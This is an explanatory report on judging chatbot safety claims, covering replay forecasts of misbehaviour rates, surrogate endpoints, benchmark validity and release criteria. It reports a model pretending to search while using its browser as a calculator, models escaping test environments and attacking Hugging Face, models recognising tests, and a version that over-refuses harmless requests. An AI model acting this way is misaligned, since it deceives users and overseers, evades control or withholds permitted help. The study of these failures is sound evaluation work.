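This bias can distort percentage reductions when a new model's forecast rate is compared with an old model's rate in use. In the sample that Williams and colleagues used, GPT-5.4's harassment rate in use was 63.4 per 100,000 replies. GPT-5.5's forecast rate of 56 is 12% lower, but the replay forecast for GPT-5.4 had been only 36.5. If the GPT-5.5 forecast was too low by the same factor, the real rate would be about 97, an increase of 53%. Replaying the same conversations with both models would give a fairer comparison, because some of the bias would cancel.

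Replayed conversations seem to solve most of the awareness problem. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts. It labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from several traditional tests. The traditional tests included coding tasks and exam questions, which are easy to recognise by their format. OpenAI's tests of disallowed content use prompts from real traffic, so awareness is probably not the main reason their results differed so much from behaviour in use.

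### How well the forecasts did

Williams and colleagues compared forecast rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour with the rates after release, using about 1.3 million conversations. For the nine kinds of disallowed content, 13 of the 27 changes in rate between releases were by a factor of at least 1.5. The replay method correctly predicted the direction of 12 of those 13 changes, while the tests of hard prompts predicted 7, about as many as guessing would.

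The forecasts of exact rates were less accurate. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so half of the forecasts had larger errors than that. Suppose retraining lowers a rate from 100 to 30 per 100,000 replies. A forecast of the new rate that is wrong by a factor of 1.5 would be 20 or 45, so the team would expect a reduction of 80% or 55% instead of the actual 70%.

The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay system and the real product rather than from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues estimate that if the replay system had copied the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor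 of about 2.5. This is encouraging because OpenAI can improve the replay system more easily than it can predict what users will ask.

Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2 would have been more accurate than the replay method on 9 of the 20 categories. The researchers had registered a prediction that replay would do better overall, and the results didn't support it. But replay did better on 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about before release.

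The researchers registered their forecasts before GPT-5.4 came out, then revised them after its release but before looking at the results. They later corrected mistakes in the comparison figures, and the corrections reduced their own method's advantage. These steps make the study more credible than most published percentages, though the researchers work for the company whose models they tested. Their forecasts are also only of flags from an automated grader, so they can be accurate even if the grader misses many bad replies.

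The study left out business customers, people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and anyone using ChatGPT's Temporary Chat. Someone with suicidal thoughts might be especially likely to choose a temporary chat, so the sample could underrepresent the users the chatbot team cares about most.

The method also replaces only one reply at a time, so it can't show where a whole conversation with the new model would have led. In preliminary experiments, replacing several replies didn't noticeably improve the forecasts, but rates across all conversations may be a poor guide to the few long ones in which someone gets steadily worse.

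Replay can also miss rare failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and a failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million. To test for failures this rare, developers still need prompts designed to provoke them.

Outside evaluators can't replay OpenAI's private traffic, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tested this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of chats that users had with older models in 2023 and 2024 and agreed to make public. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and were correct about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time. With errors of this size, an outside evaluator could question a claim that failures had fallen by 90%, but couldn't distinguish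 a 70% reduction from a 50% one.

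## Whether fewer flagged outputs mean less harm

Even if failures in real conversations fall by 70%, the chatbot team has shown only that the chatbot writes fewer bad replies. The team wanted fewer people to hurt themselves, and many other things affect whether a bad reply leads to an injury.

### From a reply to an injury

Suppose a user tells the chatbot that she wants to die. The detector checks only the chatbot's reply, not what she does after reading it or whether she gets hurt.

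A user may never see a flagged reply, because a filter blocks it or she has already closed the app. If the reply is long, she may read only the first few lines. The same words can also affect users differently. "It sounds like you've made up your mind" could reassure one user that the chatbot is listening but sound like permission to another.

What a user does after a chatbot replies depends on much more than the reply. Some people would do the same thing whatever the chatbot wrote, while others are undecided, and a few words could greatly affect what they do. Someone who gets a refusal might call a friend, ask a different chatbot, or give up on telling anyone. Whether an attempt leads to an injury depends on things the chatbot can't control, such as whether anyone else is at home.

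Injuries can also follow replies that the detector doesn't flag. A chatbot could keep a user who needs help talking until four in the morning and never suggest that she contact another person. Each message could be kind and too mild to flag, but she would have spent the night talking to a chatbot instead of someone who could help.

To see how much this matters, suppose the old chatbot contributes to 100 injuries a year that better replies would have prevented. Of these, 40 follow flagged replies, 35 follow bad replies that the detector missed, and 25 follow refusals. Retraining cuts flagged replies by 70%, and the injuries that follow them fall by the same share:

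| Injuries that follow | Old model | New model, no change in refusals | New model, twice as much harm from refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged replies | 40 | 12 | 12 |
| Bad replies the detector missed | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| Refusals | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| Total | 100 | 72 | 97 |

The 70% fall in flags prevents 28% of the injuries if refusals stay the same, but only 3% if the new model refuses more people who needed an answer. Eliminating all flagged replies would prevent at most 40% of them.

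The team could also miss its target while helping people. Suppose retraining halves the chatbot's failure rate in conversations about self-harm, but also makes users more willing to talk about it, so these conversations become twice as common. The number of flagged replies stays the same, so the measured reduction is zero, even though many more people have told the chatbot how they feel and received a good reply.

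### The heart drugs that met their target

Medical researchers have faced this problem for decades. They often measure a *surrogate endpoint*, such as blood pressure, in place of the outcome patients care about, such as strokes. Surrogates make trials smaller, shorter and cheaper. Manyara, Davies and colleagues (2024) report in *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* that between 17% and 78% of trials use one as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

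A well-known warning about surrogates comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST. Heart attack survivors with frequent premature heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress premature beats, so it was reasonable to hope they would also prevent deaths.

*The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, an official summary, describes the trial's design. After a pilot study with 500 patients, the full trial began enrolling in 1987. Patients had to have at least six premature beats an hour, with mild symptoms or none. They first tried the drugs openly. The researchers then randomly assigned patients to a drug or a placebo only if their premature beats had fallen by at least 80% and their short runs of rapid beats by at least 90%. Every patient in the comparison had therefore already met a percentage-reduction target.

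By March 1989, 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients had reached the randomised stage. *Preliminary report* (1989) gives the results for two of the three drugs, encainide and flecainide, after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from any cause | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Deaths from irregular heartbeats and non-fatal cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |

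Patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 4.5. That is about one extra death for every 22 patients treated. The researchers stopped giving both drugs and continued the trial with the third, moricizine. They later stopped that part early too because more patients were dying on moricizine than on placebo.

The heart monitors worked properly, premature beats were a real warning sign, and the drugs did suppress them. But the drugs also had an effect that killed people, and the researchers couldn't tell what it was.

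An earlier success had made the theory seem better supported than it was. Doctors already knew that beta blockers, another kind of heart drug, reduced deaths, but they didn't know whether the drugs did so by suppressing irregular beats or in some other way. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it released a better model along with a crisis-line button, saw fewer flags and fewer injuries, and assumed that the drop in flagged outputs explained the drop in injuries, when the button might have caused it.

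CAST shows that a plausible mechanism and a large reduction in a proxy aren't enough to establish a benefit, but it doesn't show that lowering a proxy usually causes harm. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have extended its findings too far even within cardiology, to patients whose heart conditions the trial didn't study. The comparison with chatbots is even looser, because a reply urging someone to die is a much more direct danger than a premature heartbeat. Removing such a reply probably helps at least some people.

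### Why correlation isn't enough

The same year, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a formal standard for surrogates. As Weir and Taylor (2022), in *Informed decision‐making*, explain, he required that a test for whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test for whether it affects the true outcome. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks this down into four conditions:

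1. The treatment affects the true outcome.
2. The treatment affects the surrogate.
3. The true outcome depends on the surrogate.
4. Once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment tells us nothing more about the true outcome.

The fourth is the hardest to meet. For the chatbot, it can be written as:

P(injury | flag result, model) = P(injury | flag result)

In other words, unflagged conversations must carry the same risk to users with the new model as with the old one, and so must flagged conversations.

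Suppose each model has 10,000 conversations with users at risk. Flagged conversations fall from 400 to 120. With the old model, 5% of flagged conversations and 0.5% of unflagged ones precede an injury. (These rates are invented, and probably far too high.) The new model could then lead to either of these results:

| | Old model | New model, fourth condition holds | New model, fourth condition fails |
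|---|---|---|---|
| Injuries after flagged conversations | 400 × 5% = 20 | 120 × 5% = 6 | 120 × 5% = 6 |
| Injuries after unflagged conversations | 9,600 × 0.5% = 48 | 9,880 × 0.5% = 49 | 9,880 × 0.65% = 64 |
| Total injuries | 68 | 55 | 70 |

In the last column, the new model's unflagged replies are slightly worse than the old model's, perhaps because more of them are cold refusals. Injuries rise by about 3% although flags fall by 70%. Flagged conversations are still nearly eight times as likely as unflagged ones to precede an injury, so a researcher who checked only that correlation would conclude that flags were an excellent proxy for harm.

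In the middle column, the fourth condition holds, but a 70% fall in flags produces only a 19% fall in injuries because most injuries follow unflagged conversations. A valid surrogate can therefore show that a treatment works without showing how large its effect is.

Flags and injuries could be correlated even if the chatbot's replies had no effect on anyone. The users in most danger may write the messages that are hardest to answer well, so they would get more flagged replies and suffer more injuries, but better replies wouldn't prevent those injuries. In CAST, patients whose premature beats were easy to suppress had a lower risk of dying from an irregular heartbeat than patients whose beats were hard to suppress, even after researchers adjusted for other differences between them. Easy suppression was a sign of a healthier patient, but little evidence of whether the drugs were safe. Similarly,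 the conversations that are easiest to fix may be the ones with users who were never in much danger.

Few measurements could pass Prentice's test. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the test's main requirement a very high and probably unrealistic standard. A surrogate can also pass the test for one treatment and fail it for another. Even if flags are a good guide to the effects of retraining, they might be a poor guide to the effects of a filter, which replaces bad replies with refusals.

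### The smallest fall that predicts a benefit

A more practical approach is to look at earlier trials. Weir and Taylor distinguish two relationships between a surrogate and the outcome. The patient-level relationship is whether people with better surrogate results also have better outcomes. The trial-level relationship is whether treatments that improved the surrogate more also improved the outcome more. The second matters most for deciding whether a new treatment works, and estimating it takes data from many trials. According to British guidance they quote, patient-level association isn't sufficient on its own, especially when it comes from a single trial.

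With enough trials, researchers can calculate the *surrogate threshold effect*, which Burzykowski and Buyse (2006) define as the smallest effect on the surrogate that predicts a non-zero effect on the true outcome. The prediction has to allow for some treatments having done better or worse than the general pattern.

For example, suppose that in past chatbot interventions, harm fell on average by half as much as flags did, and that a 95% prediction interval for a new intervention extends 30 percentage points either side of that:

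predicted fall in harm = 0.5 × fall in flags ± 30 points

| Fall in flags | Predicted fall in harm | Prediction interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | −15% to 45% |
| 50% | 25% | −5% to 55% |
| 60% | 30% | 0% to 60% |
| 70% | 35% | 5% to 65% |
| 90% | 45% | 15% to 75% |

A negative number means harm increases. A 50% fall in flags is compatible with no benefit, or with slightly more harm. The threshold is 60% (30 / 0.5), and only a larger fall predicts a benefit across the whole interval. A 70% fall implies harm drops by at least 5%, which would be a much better reason for the chatbot team to choose 70% than how ambitious it sounds.

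The threshold depends heavily on how consistent the past interventions were. If the interval were ±40 points, the team would need to cut flags by more than 80%. With ±55 points, no reduction would be enough, because even if the team eliminated all flags, the predicted fall in harm would be 50%, give or take 55 points.

The team's measurement is also uncertain. The earlier fall from 100 flags to 28 could reflect a true reduction of only 57%, which is below the 60% threshold. A cautious team would require the lower end of the measured range to meet the threshold.

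The formula also assumes that the next intervention resembles the earlier ones. If the team trains its model against the detector and the earlier teams didn't, the formula will probably overestimate the reduction in harm.

### What it would take to learn this for chatbots

To calculate a real threshold for chatbots, researchers would need to know, for a range of interventions, how much flagged outputs fell and what happened to users. The reductions that OpenAI published in October 2025 cover only the chatbot's replies, not what happened to users afterwards.

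Following at-risk users would be difficult, partly because serious injuries are rare. Suppose one in 10,000 at-risk users is seriously injured in a given month, and a new model lowers that risk by 35%. With a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, a trial would need about 1.06 million at-risk users on each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The company would then have to find out what happened to all of them, and the trial would provide only one data point for the trial-level relationship.

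Researchers could start by measuring outcomes that are more common than injury. Weir and Taylor describe *intermediate endpoints*, such as symptoms or the ability to exercise, where an improvement is valuable to patients even if it doesn't affect survival. For a chatbot, these might include whether users who agree to a follow-up feel less distressed the next day, or have told another person how they feel. Improving either outcome wouldn't guarantee fewer injuries, but both are facts about the user rather than the chatbot's text.

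Manyara and colleagues advise trial teams to consider collecting data on the outcome that matters even when their trial is too small to detect a difference in it. Such data can help other researchers validate the surrogate later and can reveal harms that the surrogate misses. A safety team could similarly track outcomes for a few thousand volunteers. It couldn't prove that a model prevented injuries, but it might notice if people who got refusals stopped seeking help.

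Researchers have measured outcomes for another kind of AI system, software that predicts which people need help. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reviews several cases, with mixed results. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. But an observational study of a Wisconsin system for predicting school dropout suggested that it had little or no effect on pupils' success. In another trial, randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that recommended the best programme for each unemployed person, but they largely ignored it.

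These systems advise institutions, whereas a chatbot talks directly to the person at risk, so the findings don't fully apply to chatbots. They do provide real examples of failures between a system's output and its effect on people, such as the caseworkers' tool, which could have made excellent recommendations and still helped nobody.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) come closest to linking flagged replies with harm to teenagers, using a small benchmark. They gave current models mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers and graded the replies on skills expected of a therapist, such as showing empathy and understanding. They combined the grades with estimates of how many teenagers use each chatbot for this kind of advice, how common each problem is, and how serious it is.

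In scenarios about suicide attempts, 12.5% of replies fell short of "Good" for both OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5. But the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, mainly because Yu and colleagues put ChatGPT's share of these teenage users at 59% and Claude's at 3%. The gap is therefore useful for judging where an improvement would reach the most teenagers, but it is very weak evidence about which model is safer to talk to.

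This is a better basis for setting priorities than the failure rates alone, but Yu and colleagues state that it doesn't estimate how many people come to harm. The burden depends on a series of assumptions, including how often teenagers have these conversations. A language model also did the grading, and its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of a sample of only 30 items.

### What safety benchmarks measure

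Yu and colleagues also reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that only 79 (38%) explicitly based their definitions or measurements on an established framework, regulation or social standard. The rest may still measure something useful, but readers have less basis for deciding what a score means outside the test. For example, halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve anyone's exposure to harm, because nobody has shown that exposure falls in proportion to the score.

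The 38% is also not the share of benchmarks that predict harm, because a benchmark could copy its definition of dangerous advice from a regulation without anyone checking whether models with better scores hurt fewer people. Yu and colleagues call this a "proxy-of-a-proxy" problem, in which a benchmark's designers first reduce safety to a set of prompts and then reduce the responses to a number. They found that 68% of the benchmarks test isolated, single-turn exchanges, which leaves out the kind of long night-time conversation described above. They coded the benchmarks by hand and warn that the exact counts are only indicative.

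A safety score that doesn't track harm may track something else, such as how capable a model is. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, using four benchmarks for AI agents and up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of the benchmarks, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an agent did and judges whether the behaviour was unsafe.

The answer depended on the scoring method. A score that gave equal weight to recognising safe and unsafe records correlated strongly with results on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 means that two tests rank the models identically. A score that counted only how many safe records a model recognised as safe had a correlation of 0.16. A developer could therefore improve the first score by training a more knowledgeable model, without making it behave more safely as an agent.

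R-Judge's headline score is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and about 53% of the records are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would therefore score 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with usable results, even though all five could tell safe and unsafe records apart to some extent.

Another of the benchmarks, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks and measures how much of each they complete, so an agent that tries to do something harmful and fails counts as safe. Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models that completed the three main benchmarks, and the second-lowest score on difficult science questions. Its AgentHarm score doesn't show whether it refused the harmful tasks or was unable to do them. Weak models aren't always safe by this measure, since Mistral Nemo did even worse on the science questions and also had one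 of the worse AgentHarm scores. But if an update accidentally made an agent worse at using tools, its completion of harmful tasks could fall by 70% for that reason alone.

Llama 3.1 8B was also the worst of the 18 at recognising safe records on R-Judge, where it wrongly called 96% of them unsafe. A company choosing between models could make opposite choices depending on which of these scores it used. The scores can differ without either benchmark being wrong, because resisting harmful requests and judging other agents' behaviour are different skills.

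After Wang and colleagues adjusted for the models' knowledge, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 with results on a separate jailbreak test. This suggests that AgentHarm measures a real tendency to go along with harmful requests, although both tests measure similar behaviour and neither measures harm in actual use.

The study also shows that a small sample can mislead. Among the first seven models, those that did better on AgentHarm tended to do worse at recognising safe records, with a correlation of −0.64, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. An estimate of how flags relate to injuries could mislead in the same way if it were based on seven releases of a chatbot.

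In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) similarly conclude from a survey of 373 studies that safety scores can improve while the property they are supposed to represent remains uncertain. They recommend reporting a model's capability, its behaviour under attack and its developer's openness separately instead of combining them into one safety score. Separate reporting would make it harder to mistake a gain in capability for a gain in safety, though it wouldn't show whether users are better off.

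### When the output is the harm

For some outputs, little or nothing else has to happen before someone is harmed. If a chatbot gives a stranger someone's private medical records, that person has lost their privacy whatever the stranger does next. A sexual image of a real child is an abuse of that child as soon as it exists. In these cases, a 70% fall in such outputs is close to a 70% fall in the harm, as long as the detector is accurate and the count comes from real use.

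The number of flagged outputs is still an imperfect measure of harm. An address sent to a violent former partner is far more dangerous than the same address sent to a bored teenager, though each counts as one leak. People who can't get abuse images from one system may get them from another, so one company's reduction may be larger than the fall in the total across all systems. A leak of invented data in a test harms nobody, so the test result is only a proxy for leaks of real data.

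If the harm in copyright cases is unauthorised copying, the output is itself the harm, but if it is the money a company could lose in court, the output is again only one step towards it. Yu and colleagues estimate that loss for a medium-sized service using GPT-4 Turbo. They multiply a failure rate of 0.6% on copyright requests by the share of queries that try to get around the model's rules (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to legal action (0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and an average award of about $31,600. This gives roughly $14,000 a year, which they present only as an order of magnitude. A 70% fall in failures would cut the estimated loss by 70%, but only because the formula assumes that the other factors stay the same.

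Someone could make a similar argument about the suicidal user. We would condemn a doctor who told a patient to kill himself, whether or not the patient did, and a company can likewise decide that its chatbot must not write such things, whatever the effect on injuries. This is a good reason to count bad replies and to want fewer of them, but it supports a claim about the chatbot's conduct, not a claim that fewer people hurt themselves. A team that relies on this argument also has to judge the rest of the chatbot's conduct by the same standard, including how it treats the users it refuses to answer.

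## How to set criteria that support a claim of safety

The chatbot team chose its 70% target without first deciding what it would claim if the retraining succeeded. A better order is to write the claim first, then work out what result would support it.

### From the claim to the number

Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish three kinds of claim based on a measured rate. "The detector flagged 120 of these 10,000 responses" only describes the test. "The new model gives fewer bad responses to users in distress" generalises to people who weren't in the test. "The new model is safer" is a judgement about what matters, and it can be wrong even if the team measured both models' rates perfectly, just as a drug that improves survival may not be the better treatment once patients consider its side effects.

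Suppose the team wants to claim that the chatbot gives a seriously harmful reply in at most 1 in 10,000 conversations about self-harm. The reduction it needs follows from that claim and the old model's rate:

required reduction = 1 − (acceptable rate / baseline rate)

| Baseline rate | Reduction needed to reach 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 70% |
| 2 in 10,000 | 50% |
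| 1 in 20,000 | none |

A 70% reduction target matches the acceptable rate only if the old rate is about 3.3 times as high. If the chatbot starts at 1 seriously harmful reply per 100 conversations, a 70% reduction leaves 30 per 10,000, which is 30 times the acceptable rate of 1 per 10,000. If it starts at 2 per 10,000, the team could reach the acceptable rate with a 50% reduction and still miss the target.

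The acceptable rate can itself come from a number of cases:

acceptable rate = acceptable number of cases / expected number of conversations

If the chatbot has 500,000 conversations about self-harm each month, and the company decides it can't justify more than 50 seriously harmful replies in that time, the acceptable rate is 1 in 10,000. If use doubles, the rate has to halve, and the reduction needed from a baseline of 2 in 10,000 rises from 50% to 75%. A claim about injuries would also require evidence of how large a fall in flags predicts any benefit to users. Researchers haven't yet collected that evidence for chatbots.

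### Who decides what is acceptable

No calculation can show that 50 seriously harmful replies a month are acceptable. Some people would reasonably say that the only morally acceptable number is zero, but no test can show that a rate is zero, so a company that runs a chatbot has accepted some rate even if it hasn't written one down. If it writes the number down, other people can object to it.

The team also has to decide how sure it needs to be that the model meets the ceiling. Suppose that releasing a model that breaches the ceiling does an amount of harm L, and that holding back a model that meets it does an amount of harm D. Releasing has the lower expected cost if the probability that the model meets the ceiling is above:

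L / (L + D)

If a breach is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the team should be 95% sure that the model meets the ceiling before releasing it. If the two are equally bad, the team only needs to be more than 50% sure. In practice nobody knows precisely how bad either would be, but it helps to ask which is worse, because the usual 95% interval doesn't reflect the harm from either.

The harm a delay does depends on what people use in the meantime. Unlike a late product, which leaves people without its benefits, a late safety fix leaves them using the unfixed model. A very strict test for a safety fix can therefore harm the people it was meant to protect by keeping them on that model for longer.

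The people who built the fix, or who have promised a launch date, are badly placed to weigh these downsides. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report republished by DT Next, gives an example. Two OpenAI employees said they had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. According to the report, the executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. OpenAI's models later broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company takes security reports seriously but needs to move faster.

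OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy on the most serious risks, divides these decisions among several groups. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards. The company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. This is better than leaving the decision to the team that built the model, but the people at risk have no part in it. For the chatbot, the company could ask a panel of clinicians and people who have been suicidal to set the ceiling, after the team has explained the downsides of a delay.

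### What else the criterion needs

The team should name the harm and give its evidence that flagged replies contribute to it. Otherwise, a large fall in flagged replies could count as success even if those replies are unrelated to injuries. If the evidence is weak, the team should claim only that the chatbot behaves better.

Each level of severity needs its own maximum failure rate, so that a fall in mild failures can't hide a rise in severe ones. For the worst failures, that maximum may be too low to verify with any test. Suppose a team wants to know whether a failure rate is p or half of p. Kaur calculates that if p is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even finding no failures in 100,000 independent prompts won't double the odds in favour of the lower rate. The criterion then has to require other evidence, such as attempts by skilled attackers.

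These attempts are useful only if the attackers succeed much less often against safe models than against unsafe ones. For example, one tester might be able to get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones, while another can get it from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. By Kaur's formula, five failed campaigns by the first tester provide slightly less evidence of safety than a single failed campaign by the second.

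The criterion should also name the old model and require both models to answer the same prompts in the same period, so that an unusually bad month can't serve as the baseline. People should check the detector's accuracy on both models' replies, because a change of style can lower the number of flags without making the replies better. The whole confidence interval should have to satisfy the pass rule, which makes passing by luck less likely.

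A *sealed test set* is a set of prompts that nobody working on the model can see, so the team can't train the model on them or choose the version that happens to do well on them. This protection weakens with use, because each time the team learns a result, it can keep whichever version did better. The criterion therefore has to limit how often the team may use the set. If engineers read the failed prompts to find out what went wrong, they need new prompts for the next test.

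### How much usefulness to give up

The team also has to limit over-refusal. If it only checks that the new model doesn't refuse statistically significantly more harmless requests than the old one, a much worse model will often pass when the test is small.

Medical researchers avoid this problem with a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest loss they would accept in return for a new treatment's other advantages. They fix the margin before the trial. The treatment passes only if the whole confidence interval for the loss is below the margin, so a trial with too little data can't pass.

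Suppose the chatbot team sets a margin of 2 percentage points, and refusals of harmless requests rise from 5% to 6%:

| Harmless requests per model | 95% interval for the rise, in points | Significant rise? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −1.8 to 3.8 | No | Not shown |
| 5,000 | 0.1 to 1.9 | Yes | Yes |

With 5,000 requests, the team can be fairly sure that the new model refuses more often, but the model still passes because the team had already decided to accept a rise of up to 2 points. With 500 requests, a team that looked only for a significant difference would have announced that the retraining hadn't increased refusals, although the rise could have been almost 4 points.

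The margin, like the ceiling, is a judgement. If users make 500,000 harmless requests a month, a margin of 2 percentage points allows up to 10,000 more refusals a month, and someone should be able to explain why the fall in bad replies justifies them. The margin also needs a fixed baseline. If each release may refuse 2 points more than the last, five releases could add 10 points in total without any of them failing the test.

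### After the test

Some failures appear only when people use a model. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. Staff saw failures that existing tests hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access. It used those failures to build new tests, began monitoring whole runs instead of single actions, and then restored limited access. The chatbot team can prepare for such failures by deciding, before release, what failure rate in use would make it withdraw the new model.

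The team should also decide before the test what happens if the model fails. In 2023, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommended that companies set risk thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each threshold, and be ready to pause development or deployment if those safeguards aren't in place. If the team waits until after the test, it will decide what a failure means already knowing how long the release would be delayed.

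Finally, the criterion needs a review date. A ceiling based on 500,000 conversations a month becomes too loose when there are two million, and a detector that worked on this year's model may not work on the next one.

### A complete criterion

The chatbot team's criterion could look like this (all the numbers are invented):

| Part | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | In conversations about self-harm, at most 1% of the new model's replies are bad and at most 0.1% are severe, and it doesn't refuse many more harmless requests than the old model. |
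| Harm | Users hurting themselves. Clinicians think that severe replies can contribute to this, but nobody knows how often, so the team won't claim fewer injuries. |
| Ceilings | 1% for bad replies of any severity, and 0.1% for severe ones, such as replies that encourage suicide. The panel of clinicians and people who have been suicidal chose both. |
| Baseline | The current model, which answers the same prompts in the same week. |
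| Test set | 20,000 messages from real conversations about self-harm, with the conversation up to that point, from users who have agreed to this. An outside evaluator keeps them sealed. |
| Detector | A classifier with a low threshold. Two clinicians read every flagged reply without knowing which model wrote it. The team checks how many of 300 known bad replies from each model the classifier catches, and corrects the counts for misses. |
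| Pass rule | The 95% intervals for both rates are entirely below their ceilings. |
| Usefulness | On 5,000 harmless requests, the 95% interval for the rise in refusals is entirely below 2 percentage points. |
| If it passes | The company releases the model and makes the claim. |
| If it fails | An interval entirely beyond its limit is a failure. The company doesn't release the model. |
| If it is inconclusive | The team tests the model once more, on a second sealed set of 60,000 messages, and counts only that result. Meanwhile the company may release the model if both rates are clearly lower than the old model's and the refusal limit is met, but it may not make the claim. |
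| Follow-up | Clinicians check samples of real conversations for three months. The company withdraws the model if the interval for either rate is entirely above its ceiling. |
| Review | After six months, or sooner if use doubles. |

Suppose the old model gives 600 bad replies (3%), of which 40 are severe (0.2%), and refuses 5% of the harmless requests. The required reductions are 67% for bad replies and 50% for severe ones. The team tries three versions of the retraining in separate projects, each with its own sealed test set, and the old model's results happen to be the same each time:

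| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad replies (1% would be 200) | 150 | 80 | 150 |
| Severe replies (0.1% would be 20) | 9 | 6 | 14 |
| Harmless requests refused | 5.4% | 9.0% | 5.4% |
| Reduction in bad replies | 75% | 87% | 75% |
| Verdict | Pass | Fail | Inconclusive |

Version A passes because all of its intervals are within their limits. The interval for severe replies, for example, runs from about 0.02% to 0.09%.

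Version B has the fewest bad replies, but its refusal rate rose by 4 points, with an interval of 3 to 5 points. It seems to have avoided some bad replies by refusing more requests.

Version C gave 14 severe replies, fewer than the 20 the ceiling allows, but the interval runs from 0.04% to 0.12%. The company may release it because it is clearly better than the old model, but can't yet claim that severe replies are below 0.1%. In the second test, Version C would pass the severity limit with 44 or fewer severe replies. A model whose true rate of severe replies was exactly 0.1% would have at most a 2.5% chance of passing each test, so allowing one retest keeps the total risk of a false claim at 5% or less.

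All three versions would have met the original 70% target, including the one that refuses too many people. That target could also have rejected a good model. If the old model had given only 400 bad replies, Version A's 150 would have been a 62.5% reduction, so Version A would have missed the target while still meeting the new criterion.

The weakest part of the criterion is probably the correction for missed replies. The team would have to use hard prompts to find its 300 known bad replies, and the detector may catch those more easily than bad replies in ordinary conversations. The intervals also don't include the uncertainty in this correction.

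### Safety cases and official guidance

A criterion like this covers one kind of failure. To decide whether a whole system is safe enough, a developer has to combine many kinds of evidence, and some people think it should do this in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) presents them as one way for developers to explain why an advanced AI system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

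In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed applying the idea to training as well. Developers would have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement-learning run on a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities make AI models harder to analyse rigorously than aircraft or nuclear plants.

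Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the proposed process:

1. The training team writes a safety case covering how it trains the model to behave well, how it contains the model, and how it monitors it.
2. Someone from another team writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
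3. Senior leaders review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During training, the run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
5. If someone finds a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company starts a plan to pause all the affected runs.

Auditors would get enough access to check the argument, and OpenAI would publish its findings after investigating a serious incident. The proposal also includes thresholds for blocking a training run when models recognise that they are being tested, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The article notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

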